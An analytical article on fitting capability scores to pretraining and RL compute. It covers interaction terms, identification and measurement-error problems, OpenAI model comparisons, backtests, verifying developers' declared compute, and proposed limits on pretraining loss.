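Bansal and colleagues attribute the sharpening to the fine-tuning before RL. When they ran RL on a fine-tuned model, pass@1 rose and pass@32 fell slightly, but when they ran it directly on the base model, both rose. Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues found sharpening in mathematics models that had gone straight from pretraining to RL. They also tested far more attempts, and base models often overtook RL-trained ones only after tens or hundreds of them, so a test that stops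 at 32 could miss the crossover.

The chess experiments allow a more direct test, because Shen and colleagues could estimate the probability a model gives to every legal move. Pure sharpening would raise each probability to a power $\alpha$ above 1 and rescale so that they sum to 1:

$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(\text{move}) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(\text{move})^{\alpha}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is a move's probability after fine-tuning and $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ is its probability after RL. With $\alpha = 1.35$, for example, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become about 67%, 27% and 6%. The ranking of the moves never changes, so a correct move that was ranked near the bottom stays there.

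For one 50-million-parameter model, the best single sharpening value after 750 steps of RL was 1.35, but sharpening with it accounted for only about 17% of the change in the model's move probabilities. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, and sometimes made an already likely wrong move even more likely.

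Both sides of the dispute therefore seem to be partly right, and which effect dominates depends partly on problem difficulty. The larger chess models' pass@1 rose, but their pass@16 stayed nearly flat because they became able to solve some hard puzzles and got worse at others. Extra pretraining was often a better way to raise pass@16. An analyst who uses an index of single-attempt scores will see the gains in reliability but may miss that the range of solvable problems has hardly grown.

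### The case for an interaction term

In the chess experiments, a model's score rose with RL while its pretraining stayed fixed, as it did between GPT-4o and o1. But among models given the same amount of RL, pretraining loss predicted their ranking almost perfectly. Capability is therefore weakly tied to pretraining only in the sense that it can rise without new pretraining, and how much it rises depends on the base model.

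A two-input curve can represent this with one more term:

$$S = a + b\log C_{\text{pre}} + c\log C_{\text{RL}} + h\log C_{\text{pre}}\log C_{\text{RL}}$$

Using base-10 logarithms, ten times more RL compute now adds $c + h\log C_{\text{pre}}$ points, so a positive $h$ means that better base models gain more. The chess law takes roughly this form if the developer always divides pretraining compute between model size and data in the best way. In chess, that makes $N$ grow as $C_{\text{pre}}^{0.63}$ and $D$ as $C_{\text{pre}}^{0.37}$. Putting these into $g$ gives

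$$h \approx 0.01 \times 0.63 + 0.017 \times 0.37 \approx 0.013.$$

Each tenfold increase in pretraining compute would then add about 1.3 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL.

That value applies only to small chess models on puzzles of intermediate difficulty. $h$ could be much closer to zero on an index that undoes the S-shape of benchmark scores, and it could even look negative on benchmarks that the best models have nearly saturated. An analyst fitting released models should include the term but not assume its size in advance.

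## Fitting both kinds of compute to a developer's released models

Write $p$ for the base-10 logarithm of a model's pretraining compute and $r$ for that of its RL compute. With the interaction term that the chess experiments support, the curve for model $i$ is

$$S_i = a + b\,p_i + c\,r_i + h\,p_i r_i + e_i.$$

The error $e_i$ is the difference between the model's score and the curve's value. A regression finds the values of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $h$ that minimize the sum of the squared errors. If $h$ is zero, $b$ and $c$ are the points gained from a tenfold increase in each kind of compute.

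Both logarithms should measure compute relative to a typical model in the series, so that $p = 0$ corresponds to that model's pretraining compute. If they measure it relative to 1 FLOP, $c$ is the effect of RL on a base model pretrained with a single FLOP, which isn't useful to know.

### More unknowns than models

If a developer has released six models and the analyst knows both kinds of compute for each, the analyst has six scores from which to estimate four constants, leaving only two spare scores to check the curve's fit. If the RL figures are missing, there are ten unknowns, one more than the earlier count of nine because of the interaction term. Developers seldom publish pretraining compute either, which adds six more.

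Models with almost no RL cause a separate problem, because small absolute differences in their RL compute produce large differences in its logarithm. The central estimate from earlier puts o1's RL compute at $10^{23}$ FLOP, and o1 scores 15.5 points above GPT-4o on AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index. The slope between the two models is 7.8 points per tenfold increase in RL compute if GPT-4o had $10^{21}$ FLOP of RL, but 3.9 if it had $10^{19}$. It is safer to estimate $c$ only from models that had large-scale RL and to give the others a separate constant.

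### Why the two slopes are hard to separate

Developers tend to raise both kinds of compute with each generation. Suppose one of them adds two decades of RL for every decade of pretraining, so that $r = 2p$. Without the interaction term, the curve becomes

$$S = a + (b + 2c)\,p.$$

If scores rise by 20 points per decade of pretraining, then $b = 20$ with $c = 0$, $b = 10$ with $c = 5$, and $b = 0$ with $c = 10$ all fit equally well. All three give the same forecast as long as the developer stays on the same path. But if the next model uses ten times the RL compute on an old base model, the three fits predict gains of 0, 5 and 10 points.

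Adding the interaction term makes this worse. When $r = 2p$, the product $pr$ is $2p^2$, so any bend in the scores looks like an interaction, though it could just as well come from an uneven capability scale.

In practice the correlation between the two inputs will be less than perfect, but a high correlation makes $c$ almost as hard to estimate. Suppose six models have RL compute with a standard deviation of 0.7 decades, and their scores scatter by 2 points around the true curve. If the two inputs were uncorrelated, the 95% interval for $c$ would be the estimate plus or minus about 4 points. With a correlation of 0.95, it would be plus or minus 13 points, so an estimate of 5 points per decade would be compatible with anything from −8 to 18. This calculation assumes that the analyst knows every compute figure exactly.

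Errors in the RL estimates bias the slope as well as blurring it. Random errors spread the models out along the horizontal axis without changing their scores, which flattens the line. With one input, the fitted slope is on average the true slope multiplied by

$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_u^2},$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the true spread of $r$ and $\sigma_u$ is the typical error. With a true spread of 0.7 decades and an error of 0.5, about a factor of 3, $\lambda$ is $0.49/0.74 \approx 0.66$. A true slope of 5 then looks like 3.3. An error of a whole decade would leave only a third of it.

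Dividing the fitted slope by 0.66 would correct it, but the analyst sees only the total spread of the estimates and has to guess how much of it is error. If the typical error is 0.7 decades, the same total spread gives $\lambda = 0.34$ and a corrected slope of 9.8 instead of 5.

The two problems also make each other worse. When RL compute closely tracks pretraining compute, only the part of $r$ that pretraining does not predict helps to identify $c$, and that part is small compared with the error. With a correlation of 0.95, $\lambda$ falls to 0.16, so a true slope of 5 gives an estimate of about 0.8. Most of the missing effect goes into $b$, so gains from RL appear to come from pretraining.

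### Better recipes and borrowed training

Training methods usually improve over the same years in which compute grows. If a tenfold increase in RL compute adds $c$ points, better methods add $m$ points a year at fixed compute, and RL compute grows by $g$ factors of ten a year, a fit that ignores the methods estimates a slope of $c + m/g$ instead of $c$. With $c = 5$, $m = 3$ and $g = 1$, the estimate is 8. If RL compute grows half as fast, the estimate is 11, so the error is larger when compute grows slowly relative to the improvement in methods.

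Plenty of evidence suggests that recipes matter this much. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) found that accuracy on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond rises by about 12 percentage points per decade of compute above $10^{24}$ FLOP, but that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 scored higher than older ones with the same compute. A forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, shows the same pattern in METR's time horizons, where Qwen2 72B is far ahead of GPT-3.5 at roughly equal compute. The obvious fix is to add release date to the regression, but its effect is one more unknown to estimate, and for a single developer the date rises along with both kinds of compute.

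Distilled models distort the fit in the other direction because they have high scores but little RL of their own. Suppose three models have $10^{23}$, $10^{24}$ and $10^{25}$ FLOP of RL and score 140, 145 and 150, a slope of 5 points per tenfold increase in RL compute. Adding a model that has $10^{22}$ FLOP of RL but scores 147 because it learned from a stronger model's outputs lowers the fitted slope to 1.4. If the analyst can identify distilled models, leaving them out is better than trying to correct for them.

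### OpenAI's four models

OpenAI's models from 2024 and early 2025 are the one closed family with usable contrasts. From o1 to o3 the main change was more RL, and from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 it was more pretraining. These are the gains on AECI, from the scores that Kaplan published, on Epoch AI's ECI, and on the original scale of Ho and colleagues:

| | AECI | ECI | Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
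| Gain from o1 to o3 | 6.5 | 4.4 | 0.23 |
| Gain from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | 10 | 8.8 | 0.32 |
| First gain divided by the second | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

The ratio in the last row does not depend on a scale's zero or unit, so its variation across indices shows how much the choice of index alone can matter. The scores also have errors. If the errors in Epoch AI's scores for o1 and o3 are independent, the 90% interval for the gain between them is roughly 2.3 to 6.5 points.

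OpenAI's chart suggests that o3 had ten times o1's RL compute, which makes $c$ 6.5 AECI points per tenfold increase. If o3 actually had thirty times as much, perhaps because the chart left out grading or synthetic data, $c$ is $6.5 / \log_{10} 30 \approx 4.4$.

The pretraining step is harder to size, because OpenAI has not published the compute for either GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. Three rough arguments give different answers:

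- Each whole version number up to GPT-4 meant about 100 times more pretraining compute, so half a version number might mean tenfold. GPT-4o's own compute may not fit this pattern, however.
- Meta's models offer an exchange rate between compute and ECI points. If Meta trained every size in a family on the same amount of text, compute rises in proportion to size. Llama 2 then gained 15 points per decade between 7 and 70 billion parameters, while Llama 3.1 gained 8 between 8 and 405 billion. At those rates, GPT-4.5's 8.8 points correspond to between 4 and 13 times GPT-4o's compute.
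- The loss points to a smaller step. 机器之心 reports that an internal OpenAI model reached a loss of 0.732 in November 2026, so better pretraining could have removed at least 0.172 of GPT-4o's 0.904. GPT-4.5 removed 0.028, or at most 16% of that. In the Chinchilla formula a decade of compute removes about 30%, which makes the step at most half a decade, or roughly threefold. Those constants come from different text, and if loss falls more slowly with compute on OpenAI's code, the step was larger.

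The second argument is also partly circular, since it uses Meta's value of $b$ to work out OpenAI's. A range of 3 to 30 times seems fair for the increase in compute. The 10-point gain then gives a $b$ of 21 for a threefold increase, 10 for a tenfold increase and 7 for a thirtyfold increase.

Dividing these by the two values of $c$ implies that a tenfold increase in pretraining compute is worth between 1 and 5 times as much as a tenfold increase in RL compute. Ord's estimate for frontier models was 3, and the chess experiments gave 2.6 to 4. OpenAI's scores are compatible with all of these estimates, but also with a tenfold increase being worth the same for both kinds of compute.

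### A perfect fit with nothing left to test it

To see how little the four models can confirm, measure both kinds of compute from GPT-4o, assume that both steps were tenfold, and set $h$ to zero. Write $x$ for the number of decades by which o1's RL compute exceeded GPT-4o's. The scores of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 give four equations:

$$a = 127, \qquad a + b = 137, \qquad a + cx = 142.5, \qquad a + c(x+1) = 149.$$

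The solution is $a = 127$, $b = 10$, $c = 6.5$ and $x \approx 2.4$. The curve passes exactly through all four scores, as it would for almost any other four. If o1 had scored 135, the fit would still be perfect, with $c = 14$ and $x = 0.57$. The only available check is whether $x$ is believable. A value of 2.4 decades means that o1 used 240 times as much RL compute as GPT-4o, which would not be surprising, but outsiders can't verify it.

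Adding the two gains gives a predicted score of 149 + 10 = 159 for GPT-4.5 with o3's RL, a model that OpenAI never released. This prediction requires no compute estimates, since it adds an observed difference to an observed score, but it assumes that $h$ is zero. A value of 1 would raise the prediction to about 162, and a value of −1 would lower it to about 156. None of the four scores depends on $h$, because none of these models had both more pretraining and more RL than GPT-4o.

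The equations also leave out the longer reasoning of o1 and o3, the extra compute GPT-4.5 uses per token because it is larger, and the nine months of improvements in data and methods between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

The most awkward difference is o3's base model, which may have been GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 has an ECI score of 137.5, compared with 129.4 for the last version of GPT-4o. This 8-point gain came without reasoning training and is nearly twice the gain from o1 to o3. If all of it came from pretraining and carried over to o3, the extra RL would have lowered o3's score by about 4 points, which is implausible. The pretraining losses of the base models for o1 and o3 are almost equal, so GPT-4.1 more likely gained those points after pretraining, from methods whose effects overlap with those of RL on a reasoning model. A "non-reasoning" model from 2025 is therefore a poor substitute for a model with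 no RL.

### Later OpenAI models

GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, is the closest match to the missing model. thezvi notes that its pretraining loss is similar to GPT-4.5's. On the ECI, adding the two gains predicts 155.9 for GPT-4.5 with o3's RL, and GPT-5.5 scored 158.7, with a 90% interval from 156.4 to 161.5. This looks encouraging, but GPT-5.5 came out a year after o3, and OpenAI has not said how much RL it had. At 4.4 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, about four times o3's RL compute would explain the extra 2.8 points, but so would a modest improvement in the recipe or a positive interaction between pretraining and RL.

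We can use GPT-5.2 to check roughly for the interaction. Its loss was close to GPT-4's, and it scored 153.3. GPT-5.5 scored 5.4 points higher than GPT-5.2, while GPT-4.5 scored 8.8 points higher than GPT-4o. If stronger pretraining and heavier RL reinforced each other, the gain should have been larger between the two reasoning models. The difference between the gains is well within the error of the scores, about 5 points either way, so we can say only that there is no sign of a large positive $h$.

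The fit predicts poorly further from the original data. OpenAI has published losses, so an analyst can use loss in place of pretraining compute and avoid having to estimate how much that compute grew between models. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, AECI rose by 10 points and loss fell by 0.028, a gain of about 3.6 points for each 0.01 drop in loss. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.141 below o3's, so the same rate predicts a score of about 199 even with no more RL than o3. Its actual score is 176.4, according to 机器之心.

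The fit misses by 23 points, which is a clear failure, and more RL would widen the miss. Even if the fall in loss explains the whole gain since o3, each 0.01 drop in loss added only 1.9 points. Perhaps part of GPT-4.5's gain had nothing to do with loss, or loss on OpenAI's own code has fallen faster than general ability has risen. RL may also add less to a stronger base model. A straight line through four models can't distinguish these explanations, and it is not reliable for base models much better than GPT-4.5.

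### Comparing siblings on one base model

If two models share a base model, subtracting one score from the other removes both $a$ and the direct effect of pretraining:

$$S_2 - S_1 = (c + h\,p)(r_2 - r_1) + (e_2 - e_1).$$

With $h$ at zero, the analyst doesn't need to know the pretraining compute at all. Epoch AI's scores include several pairs that do share a base model or, going by their names and dates, probably do:

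| Pair | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 128.8 | 142.7 | 13.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 133.1 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct and Thinking, July 2025 | 139.0 | 144.8 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2 and K2 Thinking | 140.6 | 146.1 | 5.5 |

The gains shrink as the starting score rises, which would look like a negative interaction in the regression. A more likely reason is that the later non-reasoning models had already gained from RL, either directly or through distillation, as DeepSeek-V3 had. If so, the two models in each pair differ less in RL compute than they appear to. The size of that difference is unknown for most pairs.

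A pair of models with a stated compute ratio is more useful than several pairs without one. Digital Applied reports a twentyfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute for Cursor's Composer 1.5 over its predecessor. That is 1.3 decades, so each point of difference between the two models' scores would add 0.77 to the estimate of $c$. Anyone with access to both models could measure that difference without inside information.

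An analyst could also borrow estimates from experiments on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. Those experiments showed that the RL slope itself is risky to borrow. The ratio of $b$ to $c$ may carry over better than either slope because it does not depend on the unit of the capability scale, but nobody has shown that it carries over better.

### Pooling developers

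A single developer releases too few models to fit the curve, so the natural next step is to combine models from several developers. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) did this for pretraining compute in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, using 77 base models from 21 families. A family is a set of models made with one recipe at different sizes. They first reduced the benchmark scores to a few underlying measures of capability, which were the weighted averages of scores that varied most across models. One such measure accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and three accounted for about 97%.

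Within each family, capability rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute:

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$$

Each family $f$ has its own slope $\theta_f$ and height $\nu_f$, so families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. For families with comparable compute figures, the line accounted for more than 90% of the variation. Ruan and colleagues call the approach observational because it uses existing models instead of training new ones.

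Much of the predictive power of Ruan and colleagues' method comes from predicting one kind of score from another. They predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent, a model that acts over many steps, from its scores on simpler benchmarks, using a relationship fitted only to models weaker than GPT-3.5. Because this kind of prediction doesn't use compute, it works for a closed model whose compute is unknown, but it can't show how much RL the model had. Predicting from compute requires a slope for each model family, and Ruan and colleagues warn that these slopes are often fitted to only three to five models.

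Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, reduce the number of unknowns by letting all families share the same slopes. In their model each underlying skill $\theta$ depends on the number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$ as

$$\theta = \alpha_f + \beta_1 \log N + \beta_2 \log D + \beta_3 \log N \log D.$$

This equation has the same form as the two-input regression, with different inputs. Economists use this form to describe how output depends on labour and capital when each affects the value of the other. Only $\alpha_f$ differs between families, so one model from a new family is enough to place that family on the curve. In tests on 12 benchmarks, the equation's predictions for held-out families were about as accurate as, or better than, those of a simpler version without shared skills.

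With the two kinds of compute in place of $N$ and $D$, fitting five developers separately takes 20 constants, while fitting them together with shared slopes takes only 8. If each developer has six models, there are 30 scores, so the shared fit leaves 22 to test the curve. Pooling the developers also weakens the correlation between the two inputs if they split their compute differently. However, the RL compute figures would still be missing for all 30 models.

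In Sloth, Polo and colleagues intend $\alpha_f$ to absorb everything particular to a family, including its post-training, and they treat base models and their instruction-tuned versions as separate families. That suits their purpose, but an analyst who put reasoning models in separate families would hide most of the effect of RL in $\alpha_f$ and find a $c$ close to zero. Reasoning and non-reasoning models from one developer therefore have to share a constant, even though $c$ then includes the developer's improvements to its training recipe.

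The assumption of shared slopes is doubtful too. On the ECI, Meta's families gained 15 points per tenfold increase in compute in one generation and 8 in the next. In the forum post on time horizons, ten times more compute went with tasks 5 times longer across developers, but only 3.2 times longer among GPT models alone. A compromise is to give each developer its own slope but assume that the slopes cluster around a common average, which pulls the estimate for a developer with few models close to that average.

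Nobody appears to have published a fit of this kind that uses RL compute as an input for released frontier models. Denain's fit left out o1 because no compute estimate existed, and the forum post had no figures for o1 or o3. One commenter on the post objected that a single compute total was the wrong input, since R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both trained with RL, lie above the line through the older GPT models. Another had asked o3 to guess an "effective training compute" for each OpenAI model, but admitted this did not really make sense. The closest attempt from 2026 is Shen and colleagues' chess law, which they could fit because they had trained every model themselves.

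### What backtests say about forecasting from compute

A backtest fits a method to older models and checks its forecasts against newer ones. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups and predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups.

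Each method starts from either pretraining compute or release date. Some predict the benchmark directly. Others first predict a general measure of capability, either the main component of Ruan and colleagues or an Elo rating based on people's preferences between pairs of answers. These are the typical errors for the best models of their time, in percentage points:

| Route to the benchmark score | From pretraining compute | From release date |
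|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through main component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was a better predictor than compute on two of the three routes. It has no direct effect on a model, but among leading models, compute grows and recipes improve over time. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores directly for all the models, including small and inefficient ones, compute did better, with an error of 10.2 points against 14.6. This fits another commenter's suggestion on the forum post that looking only at frontier models hides much of the effect of compute. A developer's flagship releases include only frontier models.

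The compute figures in this study cover pretraining only. For models trained on more text than the most efficient amount, Pimpale and colleagues used the smallest compute that would have reached the same loss. An analyst can do the same for $p$ when model size and training text are public. Pimpale and colleagues did not correct for RL or answer-time compute, and warned that their forecasts might be too low as a result.

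Their results also show how much the test setup can matter. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% with a simple program that let it run commands and edit files, and 62% with the best public one. Careful compute estimates can't correct a fit that mixes scores from the two setups.

### Ranges instead of single values

When the data can't determine a value, the analyst can give each unknown a range and carry the ranges through the calculation. In a Bayesian fit, each range becomes a prior, a probability distribution that the scores then update. The calculation weights each piece of evidence by one over its squared error. Suppose a developer's six models alone give $c = 9$ with a standard error of 4.1, while other evidence suggests 5 with an error of 1.5. The combined estimate is 5.5, with an error of 1.4. Nearly all of this result came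 from the other evidence, so the analyst should show the estimates from before and after the update side by side.

The ranges must also account for correlated uncertainty between models. The RL compute estimates for o1 and o3 are each uncertain by about a factor of 10, but their ratio is uncertain by only a factor of about 1.5. Even if each estimate were off by at most half an order of magnitude, treating them as independent would put the increase from o1 to o3 anywhere between 0 and 2 orders of magnitude. The slope would then be at least 3.3 AECI points per order of magnitude, with no upper limit. Using the ratio directly gives a slope of 5.5 to 7.9, if the chart shows what it seems to show.

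Bounds are a simpler alternative that needs no probabilities. For the developer that adds two decades of RL for each decade of pretraining and gains 20 points, $b + 2c = 20$. If neither kind of compute lowers scores, $c$ lies between 0 and 10. OpenAI's models suggested that $b$ is between 1 and 5 times $c$. If that also holds for this developer, $c$ lies between 2.9 and 6.7.

If the errors in estimated RL compute are random, we can also bound the true slope. When RL compute is the only input, as in a comparison of siblings, these errors make the fitted slope too low. Dividing the fitted slope by $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for, gives a value that is too high. A fitted slope of 3.3 with an $R^2$ of 0.6 therefore means a true slope between 3.3 and 5.5, apart from chance variation in a small sample. The bound does not cover errors that grow from one generation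 to the next, such as overestimating each newer model's RL compute by more than the last.

### Checks that reveal a bad fit

A high $R^2$ is no reassurance with this few models. The GPT-only version of the forum post's fit looked much better than the pooled one, but it had four points and a line uses up two. These checks reveal more:

- Leave out each model in turn and refit. If $c$ changes sign or doubles when one model goes, the estimate depends on that model, and the first thing to find out is whether the developer distilled it.
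- Fit the curve without the newest model and predict its score, as Pimpale and colleagues did. Then do the same with release date as the only input. If the date predicts just as well, the compute estimates have added nothing.
- Replace the RL figures with the models' order of release. If $c$ looks equally convincing, it may be measuring time.
- Refit with another index and another token limit, and compare the ratio of $b$ to $c$. For OpenAI's four models, changing the index alone moved it by more than 40%.
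- Plot the errors against release date. If the newest models all lie above the curve, better recipes are the likely cause. If they lie below it, the benchmarks may be close to saturation.
- Work out what the fit implies about quantities it was not trying to estimate, such as GPT-4o's RL compute or the score of a base model with no RL. Impossible values there mean that the slopes are wrong too.

The most informative check is to run the procedure on simulated data. The analyst picks true values for the constants, generates scores for models with the same compute figures as the real ones, adds realistic errors to the scores and the RL estimates, and fits the curve a few thousand times. With the earlier correlation of 0.95 and errors of half an order of magnitude, a true RL slope of 5 would be estimated as about 0.8 on average, and often as a negative number. An analyst who sees this before fitting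 the real models will know to report a bound on the slope.

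## Judging a developer's declared compute with the fitted curve

Suppose a developer declares that an unreleased model took $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to train, without saying how much of that was RL. An analyst can use the fitted curve to predict the model's capability score, and an evaluator with access to the model can then compare the prediction with the real score.

### A worked example

Take slopes of 10 points for each tenfold increase in pretraining compute and 6.5 for each tenfold increase in RL compute. OpenAI's four models gave these values on the assumption that both steps were tenfold. Leave out any interaction between the two. The prediction also needs a starting point, so let the developer's previous model have scored 170 with $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP of pretraining and $10^{25}$ of RL (invented figures). If a fraction $x$ of the new total $C$ went to RL, the predicted score is

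$$S = 170 + 10\log_{10}\frac{(1-x)\,C}{9 \times 10^{25}} + 6.5\log_{10}\frac{x\,C}{10^{25}}.$$

| RL share of $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP | Change from pretraining | Change from RL | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +5.2 | −9.9 | 165.3 |
| 1% | +5.2 | −3.4 | 171.8 |
| 5% | +5.0 | +1.1 | 176.2 |
| 20% | +4.3 | +5.1 | 179.3 |
| 50% | +2.2 | +7.6 | 179.9 |

Raising RL's share of compute from 5% to 50% gives the model ten times as much RL, which adds 6.5 points to the prediction, but it also cuts pretraining by nearly half, which subtracts 2.8. The net gain is a little under 4 points. Raising the share from 0.1% to 50% adds about 14.5 points, because RL compute grows 500-fold while pretraining compute only halves.

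The split therefore matters much less once RL is a large part of the total. Doubling RL's share from 0.1% to 0.2% adds 2 points and barely reduces pretraining compute. Doubling it from 25% to 50% also adds 2 points, but the reduction in pretraining compute takes away 1.8. An analyst who is confident that the developer used at least 5% of its compute for RL can predict the score fairly well without knowing the exact share, provided the slopes are right and the recipe hasn't changed.

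Neither condition is safe to assume. OpenAI's models are compatible with a pretraining slope anywhere from 7 to 21 and an RL slope from 4.4 to 6.5. Across those ranges, and with a share between 5% and 50%, the predicted score runs from 174 to 184.

A change of recipe can move it further. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov guesses that pretraining methods that became available in 2026 are worth about three times as much compute. That would add 4.8 points in the example, which is more than the uncertainty about the split. If RL had also become three times as efficient, the gain would be 7.9 points. With the steepest slopes it would be 13, which would widen the range to 174–197.

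Anthropic's recent scores suggest that recipe changes are this large. dprkay uses a trend of 29 points a year on Anthropic's index. If total training compute grew fourfold a year with a fixed split, the example's slopes would account for only 10 of those points. The other 19 would have to come from better recipes, unless the slopes are too low for Claude. With the same slopes, compute would have to grow 57-fold a year to produce the whole trend without better recipes.

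### When the score and the declaration disagree

Suppose the evaluator measures 190, where the central prediction was about 180. At 16.5 points for a tenfold increase in both kinds of compute, the extra 10 points correspond to four times the declared total, or $1.2 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. The developer may have understated its compute, but the score would be the same if it had made its recipe four times as efficient or trained the model on the outputs of a larger one, or if the evaluator had allowed longer answers than in the tests behind the fit.

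That is a good reason to ask the developer for an explanation of what changed and for evidence, but it doesn't establish a breach. A legal threshold concerns a count of operations, and the score doesn't show which operations the law includes. Even a score of 205, above anything in the range, might only mean that the curve fails for new models. The line through OpenAI's early models was off by 23 points for GPT-6.2 Astra, though in the other direction.

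A score that agrees with the declaration is equally weak evidence of honesty. A developer that used $10^{27}$ FLOP and declared $3 \times 10^{26}$ would score less than 9 points above the central prediction, and the analyst could easily attribute that gap to a better recipe.

### Why released models may misrepresent the frontier

The analyst fits the curve to released models, but a developer may declare compute for a model kept for internal use. 机器之心 reports that the strongest model Anthropic uses internally dates from November 2026. It scored 6.9 points above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, which is about 12 weeks of progress at dprkay's 29 points a year. For OpenAI's unreleased November model, the public has a loss but no index score.

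Not every internal model is that far ahead. dprkay noticed that two internal models on METR's graph share dates with public ones and differ from them by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, and thinks they are different versions of the same pretrained models. A company can also finish a model long before releasing it. If an analyst dates models by their release, some of the newest ones may have been trained with recipes that are months old, and the fit will understate how much the recipe has changed since.

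Distillation causes a different error. Nesov guesses that Claude Opus 4.8 may have learned from the pretrained model behind Mythos 5, a larger Claude. If released models are often distilled from larger internal ones, they score high for their own compute, and a curve fitted to them will predict too high a score for the larger model. If the developer understated the larger model's compute, its actual score would also be high for the declared amount, so it could match the prediction and the understatement could go unnoticed.

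Nesov also thinks that both companies continue to pretrain existing models between releases, so Fable 5.2 would be Fable 5 with more pretraining. If so, a developer that declares a compute total should state whether it covers all the training that produced the model's parameters or only the training since the last release.

### What each disclosure would add

| Disclosure | What the analyst learns | What stays unknown |
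|---|---|---|
| RL compute in FLOP | The missing input to the fit | How efficient the recipe was |
| RL share | The same, if the total is known | The same |
| Pretraining loss | How good the base model is, including gains from better methods | Everything after pretraining |
| Scores before and after RL | How much RL added on one base model | How much compute it took |
| Audited compute accounts | Whether to trust the other figures | How much capability each FLOP bought |

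Disclosing the RL share for a single new model with a heavy RL stage would narrow the prediction by only about 4 points. Disclosing RL figures for a whole series of models would help much more, because figures for six released models would remove six of the ten unknowns in the fit.

The pretraining loss is useful because it reflects improvements in the pretraining recipe, which a FLOP count leaves out. A METR staff member, speaking personally and quoted by thezvi, prefers loss to compute because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from needing less compute for the same result.

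Scores from before and after RL would show how much of a model's performance came from RL and how much from pretraining. They wouldn't give a slope, because the base model has had no RL and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Developers would do better to publish scores from two points in the same RL run, one with ten times the RL compute of the other, tested at the same token limit. The difference between those scores would estimate $c$ for that base model and recipe without any figure for pretraining. Developers test their models repeatedly during training, so this would probably take little extra work, though they would give up some secrecy.

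All of these figures come from the developer, so somebody has to check them. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their compute allocation, for example every two weeks, and have an outside auditor verify it. They call these reports verified compute allocation disclosures. They think extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat, but they do not consider the basic version robust enough for that.

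The published totals would not reveal the RL compute of any one model. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for research that advances capabilities and 19% for serving customers. The 64% includes training, experiments and data generation. The more detailed logs underneath would list RL rollouts as internal inference, which is running models for the company's own purposes, and presumably list parameter updates as research. An auditor could add up one model's entries from both categories, but the total would be in GPU-hours, not FLOP.

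Auditors also have to rule out compute missing from the logs. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides the work into checking that the visible compute follows the claimed allocation and that no compute is hidden. The second part looks harder, since a company could rent machines elsewhere.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic also plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. Such evaluators might be able to check a model's RL compute against its logs without publishing the number, which would answer the usual objection that publishing such figures helps competitors.

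### Should developers limit pretraining loss?

OpenAI has suggested using a single number to slow development down, so whether outsiders can rely on one has become a practical question. Pachocki proposed that developers promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning. 机器之心 summarises the reasons for choosing loss: one number reflects many abilities, it does not saturate as benchmarks do, it can serve as a warning of abilities that nobody has tested for, and a developer can measure it before RL begins.

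The proposal is not yet a specific rule. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. As a result, he argues, a naive limit on loss per token would treat Anthropic's models as closer to the limit than they are. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this was not hard, and they seem right. Dividing the total loss on a text by its number of characters instead of tokens removes most of the problem, as long as everyone uses the same text.

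Kaplan agrees that developers must not let AI systems improve themselves without human oversight. Kaplan also considers loss an excellent research tool, but has three objections to using it as a limit.

First, loss doesn't reflect gains from RL. A limit set between the losses of o3 and GPT-4.5 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

The second is that developers could make the loss look worse without making the finished model worse. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding other objectives alongside next-token prediction, and letting the format of the test data drift from that of the training data. Customers don't pay for low loss, so raising it costs the developer almost nothing. Developers would have less reason to make a model look weaker on an index of finished abilities, because they would have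 to sell a worse product or lie about the scores, and auditors could more easily detect the lie.

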